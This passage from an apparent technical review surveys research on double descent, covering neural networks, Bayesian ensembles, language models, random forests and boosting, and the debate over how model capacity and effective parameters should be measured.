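Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test on modern architectures in *Deep Double Descent*. They varied the width of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the width of transformers on two translation tasks. They trained with cross-entropy, the standard logarithmic loss for classifiers, for up to 4,000 epochs on images, and replaced 0 to 20% of the image labels with wrong ones.

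With label noise, the test error peaked near the threshold size at which the network could just fit the training set. Without added noise, the error only plateaued around the threshold on CIFAR-10, but it peaked for both kinds of image network on CIFAR-100 and for the transformers. Adding noise, using more data, and augmenting the images with random crops and flips all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak toward larger networks. This is strong evidence that the peak occurs near the threshold rather than at a particular network size.

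Because the threshold depends on the data and the training as well as on the parameter count, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity. This is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which they set to 0.1. They hypothesized that when effective model complexity is well below or well above the actual sample size n, any change that increases it lowers the test error. When it is close to n, increasing it may lower or raise the test error. They could not derive the right ε or specify how close to n counts as close, so the hypothesis gives the location of the region where test error may rise, but not its width.

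Longer training also increases effective model complexity, so the hypothesis predicts a peak in test error over training time for a network of fixed size. In large ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. Test error followed a U-shaped curve in medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, so stopping early was best for them.

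The hypothesis also implies that more data can hurt, since a larger n raises the threshold and can leave a model that was well past it close to it. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000. Stopping training at the best moment removes most of these effects. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where the peak over model size persisted. They never saw more data hurt under optimal stopping.

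Later work disputed the explanation for the peak over training time. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes it to several bias-variance trade-offs overlapping during training, each with its own U-shaped curve, and reports that the peak can occur in networks on either side of the threshold. By that account, the peak resembles the one over model size in shape but has a different cause. It also depends heavily on noise. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed no peak at any width when less than 2.5% of the labels were random, but a strong one in wide networks when 10% were.

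### Steady improvement as the usual case

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues measured bias and variance separately. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two halves, trained a 34-layer ResNet on each with squared loss, and estimated the variance from how much the two networks' predictions differed. They did this for three random splits and for widths from one-eighth to four times the standard width.

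Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. The shape of the test risk depends on which is larger. In most of the experiments, bias dominated and the risk decreased as the network grew. Randomizing some of the training labels raised the variance enough to produce double descent. In one experiment with cross-entropy and only 10,000 images, the risk rose and then fell, with no first descent.

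In one run that closely resembled the 2019 experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 MNIST digits, using squared loss, and found no peak in its risk. Their main training recipe included weight decay, the counterpart of a ridge penalty for networks, which may explain the difference. Even so, evidently not every reasonable way of training such a network produces the 2019 curve.

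Yang and colleagues also analyzed a linear network with a random first layer and far more examples than input features. With a small ridge penalty, its variance peaks when the hidden layer has about half as many units as input features, even though the model is far from interpolating the training data. A peak in variance therefore does not require an interpolation threshold.

### Averaging away the peak

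Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, and that even slight noise spoils that fit. They found that averaging several networks helps considerably at the threshold. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, pursued this idea with a Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks, weighted by how well each fits the data and how plausible its parameters were beforehand.

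They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, using SGD to train eight networks at each width. To approximate the Bayesian average, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible values instead of converging. They ran eight SGLD chains per width, saved ten sets of predictions from each, and averaged the class probabilities. With 20% label noise, test cross-entropy had the usual peak for the single networks but no pronounced peak for the average.

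With completely random labels, single networks of width 14 had an average test loss of 8.66 nats (cross-entropy in natural-log units), which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The ensemble's loss was 2.30 nats, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes. That is the best possible answer when the labels are random, so the ensemble avoided false confidence but learned nothing useful. The run with 20% noise is therefore better evidence about prediction.

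Besides averaging, the SGLD method uses a prior on the weights and added noise, so Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary SGD networks. With 20% label noise, the classification error of averages of 32 or 64 networks fell steadily as width increased. With random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it. Averaging therefore accounts for part of the effect.

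Cheng and Spiegel's theory bounds the excess test loss by a sum of four terms, one of which is the added loss from using a single best-fitting network instead of the Bayesian average. In their experiments, this added loss appears to contribute heavily to the peak. The theory gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the added loss is the main cause in general. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the ensemble's loss by at most 0.019 nats, though Cheng and Spiegel note that this does not prove the sampling had converged.

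### Language models

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that regularization, including early stopping, may be the reason, and count double descent among phenomena with little direct relevance to practice.

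The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that double descent on text began when the data set exceeded the model's storage capacity. They cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes. Even allowing for how compressible text is, such a model is far too small to memorize its data, and doubling its size would not bring it near the threshold.

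The peak can return when text is scarce and training repeats it many times. Under those conditions, *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) compared autoregressive language models, which predict the next token, with discrete diffusion language models, which learn to repair corrupted passages. The diffusion models stayed below the interpolation threshold over a wider range of sizes, and their double-descent curve appeared only after many more epochs.

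## Decision trees, boosting and the dispute over capacity

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in predictors built from decision trees. Trees have no kernel norm to minimize and no weights for gradient descent to adjust, so experiments on them test whether the pattern extends beyond linear models and neural networks. Trees also have no single obvious measure of size, and critics have argued since 2020 that the tree curves result from how the experimenters defined capacity.

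### How the 2019 experiments measured capacity

A decision tree divides the input space with yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. Each test splits one region in two, and the final regions are called leaves. For a given input, the tree predicts the average label of the training examples in the same leaf. A tree with n leaves can give each of n training examples its own leaf and so interpolate the training data.

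A random forest averages many trees. The usual algorithm makes the trees differ by growing each one on a bootstrap sample (n examples drawn with replacement) and restricting each split to a random subset of the features. L2-boosting builds trees in sequence. It fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, multiplies the new tree's output by a shrinkage parameter between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the sum.

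A single tree cannot grow beyond one leaf per example, so Belkin and colleagues needed a second way to add parameters. On 10,000 MNIST digits, they first raised the maximum number of leaves in one tree to 2,000. This was enough to interpolate, because a leaf can hold several images of the same digit. They then kept that limit and averaged up to 20 such trees. Test risk followed a U-shaped curve as the single tree grew, then fell again when they added trees.

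They switched off bootstrap sampling in this experiment, so that every tree was trained on all the data and could fit it exactly. In further runs on regression tasks, the curves looked similar with and without the bootstrap. The U shape was less apparent in zero-one loss than in squared loss.

For boosting, Belkin and colleagues limited each tree to 10 leaves and added rounds until the model interpolated. They then averaged several independently built boosted forests. The shrinkage parameter was 0.85, so each tree made nearly its full correction and the training error fell quickly. Test risk showed double descent in both losses, with strong overfitting in squared loss before the interpolation threshold. The pattern was weaker with a parameter of 0.1, which shrinks each correction much more. They attributed the weaker pattern to regularization.

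Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to averaging across trees, which yields a smoother function that still fits the data exactly. A single tree's prediction jumps at the edge of each leaf. If many trees fit the data exactly but place their edges differently, their average also fits exactly and changes in smaller steps. They compared this with kernel machines, where averaging random functions drawn from a Gaussian process fitted to the data gives the minimum-norm interpolant. They had no such result for trees and did not measure how smooth the forests were.

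### Averaging without interpolation

Averaging reduces squared error whether or not the trees interpolate. If f is the average of trees h₁, …, h_B, then for any input with label y,

(f − y)² = average of (hᵢ − y)² − average of (hᵢ − f)².

If two trees predict 0 and 1 for a label of 1, their squared errors average 0.5, but their average prediction has a squared error of 0.25. When each tree's prediction has variance v and any two trees' predictions have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has the same bias as one tree and a variance of ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B. Going from 1 tree to 20 removes 95% of the variance that averaging can remove. The forest's second descent in squared loss was therefore predictable, as long as the trees differed.

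*To Bag is to Prune* (2020) made an early version of this objection, arguing that extra trees add regularization, not capacity. Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, tested this by classifying 2,000 MNIST digits as ones or not. They grew a single tree, then switched to forests of up to 500 trees, each fully grown, limited to the best size for a single tree, or limited to 10 leaves. Test loss dropped sharply in all three cases, although the 10-leaf forest's training error stayed well above zero. With bootstrap sampling, even the fully grown regression forest never reached zero training error, yet its test error fell almost exactly as it did without the bootstrap. This is direct evidence that interpolation does not cause the second descent in forests.

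The deeper forests still predicted better than the 10-leaf forest on MNIST, but whether deeper trees help depends on how noisy the data are. In Zhou and Mentch's simulations with 100 examples and 10 variables, larger trees increased a forest's test error at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, and reduced it at 0.42 and 2.07.

Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, objected to measuring a forest's capacity by its total number of leaves. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels. By this measure, an average of trees is no more complex than its members are on average, so they argued that capacity should be judged by average tree size. They trained forests of 256 trees on five tabular data sets, varying the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. As the maximum increased,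 the forests' test error kept falling on four data sets and rose slightly on the fifth, whereas the test error of single trees followed a U-shaped curve on four.

The title of Buschjäger and Morik's paper overstates what this experiment can show. They held the number of trees fixed, so they did not repeat the 2019 paper's sweep. On their axis, adding trees of the same size does not change capacity, so the second descent becomes a vertical drop. Their measure also failed to predict performance, since on four of the five data sets forests had a higher estimated complexity than single trees but predicted better. They concluded that the training algorithm matters more than capacity.

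Averages of 20 trees form a larger class than single trees, because any single tree is the average of 20 copies of itself. This is a possible defence of the 2019 paper's capacity axis. In the paper's account, however, a larger class helps because the learner can choose a simpler function from it. A random forest makes no such choice; it draws trees at random, and averaging them smooths the prediction.

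Cheng and Spiegel, whose work on averaged networks appears above, repeated the 2019 forest sweep in November 2026 with cross-entropy as the test loss. They found a pronounced peak with clean labels and a larger one with random labels. The height of these peaks depends partly on the choice of loss. A single interpolating tree gives zero probability to every class missing from the leaf that a test image reaches. Cheng and Spiegel raised these zeros to 10⁻¹², so each misclassified image has a loss of about 27.6 nats, and adding a second tree that predicts the right class removes most of that loss. A Bayesian ensemble of trees had a much lower loss near the threshold, which also fits an explanation based on averaging.

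### One curve from two axes

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, extended the objection to boosting and random features. They repeated the 2019 tree experiment, then varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, test error followed either a U-shaped curve or an L-shaped one, which falls and then levels off. When they added trees with the number of leaves fixed, the curve was always L-shaped. Double descent appeared only when they first added leaves to a single tree and then switched to adding trees. Switching earlier moved or removed the peak. Boosting behaved the same way, with rounds in place of leaves and boosted forests in place of trees.

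*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (Comesaña Cimadevila, 2025) reached the same conclusion in predicting from genomic data whether 500 samples of the tuberculosis bacterium resisted the drug isoniazid. In the combined sweep of leaves and trees, squared test error peaked at 0.145 for a tree with up to 500 leaves and fell to about 0.10 with 50 trees. When the two were varied separately, error followed a U-shaped curve as leaves increased and an L-shaped curve as trees increased. The study is small and its figures do not fully agree, since a single boosted model with 200 rounds has an error of 0.081 in the combined sweep but 0.134 in the separate one. The paper adds little to Curth and colleagues' evidence beyond a new kind of data.

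The objection is correct for trees and boosting. The experimenters' choice of when to stop enlarging the base model and start averaging determined where the peak appeared.

Random Fourier features are a harder case because only the number of features N increases. Curth and colleagues argue that a second axis is implicit in the minimum-norm solution. When N exceeds the number of examples n, that solution uses only the n directions that the examples' feature vectors span, as in the Gaussian linear model above. It therefore makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on the input's n coordinates along those directions. The directions depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Beyond N = n, extra features improve this basis without increasing the number of fitted dimensions.

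Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping only the directions along which the data varied most. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they kept more directions with the number of excess features fixed, and an L-shaped one as they added excess features with the number of directions fixed. By switching between adding directions and adding excess features at other points, they could move the peak, remove it, or create several. Some of the resulting second descents occurred in models that never interpolated.

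This result clarifies why the risk falls, but double descent in the number of features remains. Anyone who adds random features and takes the minimum-norm fit will still see the peak at N = n, because the change there follows from the method and not from an experimenter's decision. Dropping the directions with the least variation is also a form of regularization, since those directions have the small singular values that inflate errors near the threshold. Curth and colleagues found that excess features make the remaining problem better conditioned, which agrees with the earlier explanation from singular values.

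### The effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues also proposed replacing the raw parameter count with a measure that applies to all three methods. Each method predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

The effective number of parameters is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs x. If the weights sᵢ(x) do not depend on the labels and each label has independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is σ² times this sum of squares. For ordinary least squares, evaluated at the training inputs, the effective number equals the number of coefficients. For an average over k nearest neighbors, it is n/k. For a tree with one example in every leaf, it is n. Averaging B such trees can lower it to as little as n/B, because each prediction is then an average of up to B different labels.

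Statisticians had traditionally evaluated the effective number of parameters at the training inputs, where it cannot distinguish one interpolating model from another. Every such model reproduces the training labels. In the minimum-norm case, its prediction at each training input puts a weight of 1 on that input's label and 0 on the rest, so the effective number is n. The weights differ between models at new inputs, and Curth and colleagues measured them there on the task of separating zeros from other MNIST digits. In all three methods, the effective number at test inputs stopped rising where the second descent began. When they plotted test error against this number, the points from the second descent turned back to the left, and the curves became U-shaped.

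The Gaussian linear model described earlier allows an exact check. With n examples and p variables, the expected effective number at new inputs is np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it. The table uses the earlier settings of 40 examples, 100 variables in random order, total signal 1 and noise variance 0.04.

| Variables used | Effective number | Test risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.26 |
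| 16 | 28 | 1.49 |
| 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 |
| 50 | 178 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.67 |

The effective number rises toward the peak and falls after it. But the models with 16 and 100 variables have nearly the same effective number, and the larger model has less than half the risk of the smaller one because its extra variables carry signal. The points therefore lie on more than one curve. Curth and colleagues also saw this in their experiments, where extra trees or excess features moved the whole U down as well as to the left. The effective number explains the peak, but it does not alone explain why the largest models can have lower risk than the model at the sweet spot.

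*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) argues that the measure is too close to the test error it is meant to explain. The paper proves that if the labels are pure noise with variance σ² and the weights do not depend on them, the expected squared test error is σ²(1 + p/n), where p is now the effective number of parameters. This error is 2σ² for one nearest neighbor and 1.2σ² for five. Under these conditions, plotting error against p would give a straight line for any method.

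From this they conclude that the measure can never show double descent. The proof doesn't establish this, because it leaves out any signal in the labels. With signal, the error also includes bias, as the two models with similar effective numbers in the table illustrate. The objection still applies where variance causes the peak, because the horizontal axis is then largely a rescaled version of the vertical one, so the worst models must appear at the far right.

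### A rival measure

Allerbo and Schön's alternative, feature-similarity complexity, is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two different inputs. It does not use the labels' weights. The complexity is 0 when all the feature vectors are parallel, because the model can only scale one fixed pattern, and close to 1 when they are nearly perpendicular, because the model can adjust each prediction almost independently. For a single tree, the measure is the share of pairs of training examples that fall in different leaves. For a neural network, the features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, and the measure is an average over training that gives more weight to the steps that reduce the loss most.

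They repeated the main 2019 experiments, mostly with smaller samples, and added boosted trees of increasing depth. When they plotted test error against the new measure, the results differed by model.

| Model | What the experimenters increased | Second descent against feature similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, MNIST | Features | Yes |
| Random forest, MNIST | Leaves, then trees | Yes |
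| Neural network, MNIST | Hidden units | No |
| Neural network, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Hidden units | No |
| Gradient boosting, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | Tree depth | No |

Allerbo and Schön suspect that the change in starting weights at the threshold produced the second descent in the MNIST network. By their measure, the larger networks with random starting weights were less complex than the smaller ones with copied weights. The change in starting weights cannot explain their CIFAR-10 result, because they started every network in that experiment from random weights and still saw double descent as the number of hidden units grew. The double descent disappeared when they plotted test error against feature similarity instead, because complexity eventually fell as the networks grew.

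The result for forests supports the 2019 paper's capacity axis less than it seems to. Allerbo and Schön proved that averaging trees raises feature-similarity complexity whenever the trees group the examples differently. Averaging also lowers squared error, so a second descent against this measure follows almost automatically. Curth and colleagues' measure, by contrast, falls as trees are added. If every training example already has its own leaf, feature-similarity complexity on the training data is at its maximum of 1, and more trees cannot raise it. The two measures describe different properties of a forest, and neither shows that interpolation causes the improvement.

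### Boosting along a single axis

The objection to the 2019 boosting curve leaves open whether boosting can show double descent when only one setting changes. Kanoh found such a setting in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (August 2026). Popular boosting libraries save time by considering only a limited number of thresholds for each feature. Kanoh varied this number but fixed the tree depth, the number of rounds and the learning rate (the counterpart of the shrinkage parameter).

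Each leaf of a tree defines a feature that equals 1 for inputs that reach it and 0 for all others. A boosted model is a weighted sum of these features, so more thresholds give it a wider choice of features without making any tree larger. For trees of depth 2, the number of linearly independent features is at most the sum of 1, the total number of thresholds, and the product of the two threshold counts for every pair of input features. On housing data with 8 input features and 1,000 training examples, this bound reaches the number of training examples at about 47 thresholds in total.

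Kanoh found the peak near that point, where training error was already close to zero. There, a kernel computed from random trees had almost full rank and some very small eigenvalues, the condition that makes random-feature models unstable at their interpolation threshold. This account also correctly predicted that the peak would occur at fewer thresholds with deeper trees and at more thresholds with larger training sets, and that label noise would make it more pronounced without moving it much.

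The peak appeared in all three libraries Kanoh tested (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). In a wider test with CatBoost, error rose and then fell on all 18 benchmark data sets. The median rise was 0.40 standard deviations of the training labels, and the median fall was 0.46. A random forest improved steadily over the same range of thresholds. Kanoh suggests that boosting gradually fits the directions with small eigenvalues, which amplifies noise, whereas a forest only averages labels within leaves.

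These results show that boosting can produce double descent along one consistent axis, which the 2019 experiment did not show. They do not support the forest curve. They also come from extremely long training, with up to a million rounds on 1,000 examples. There was no pronounced peak after few rounds, so someone who stops boosting early is unlikely to see one.
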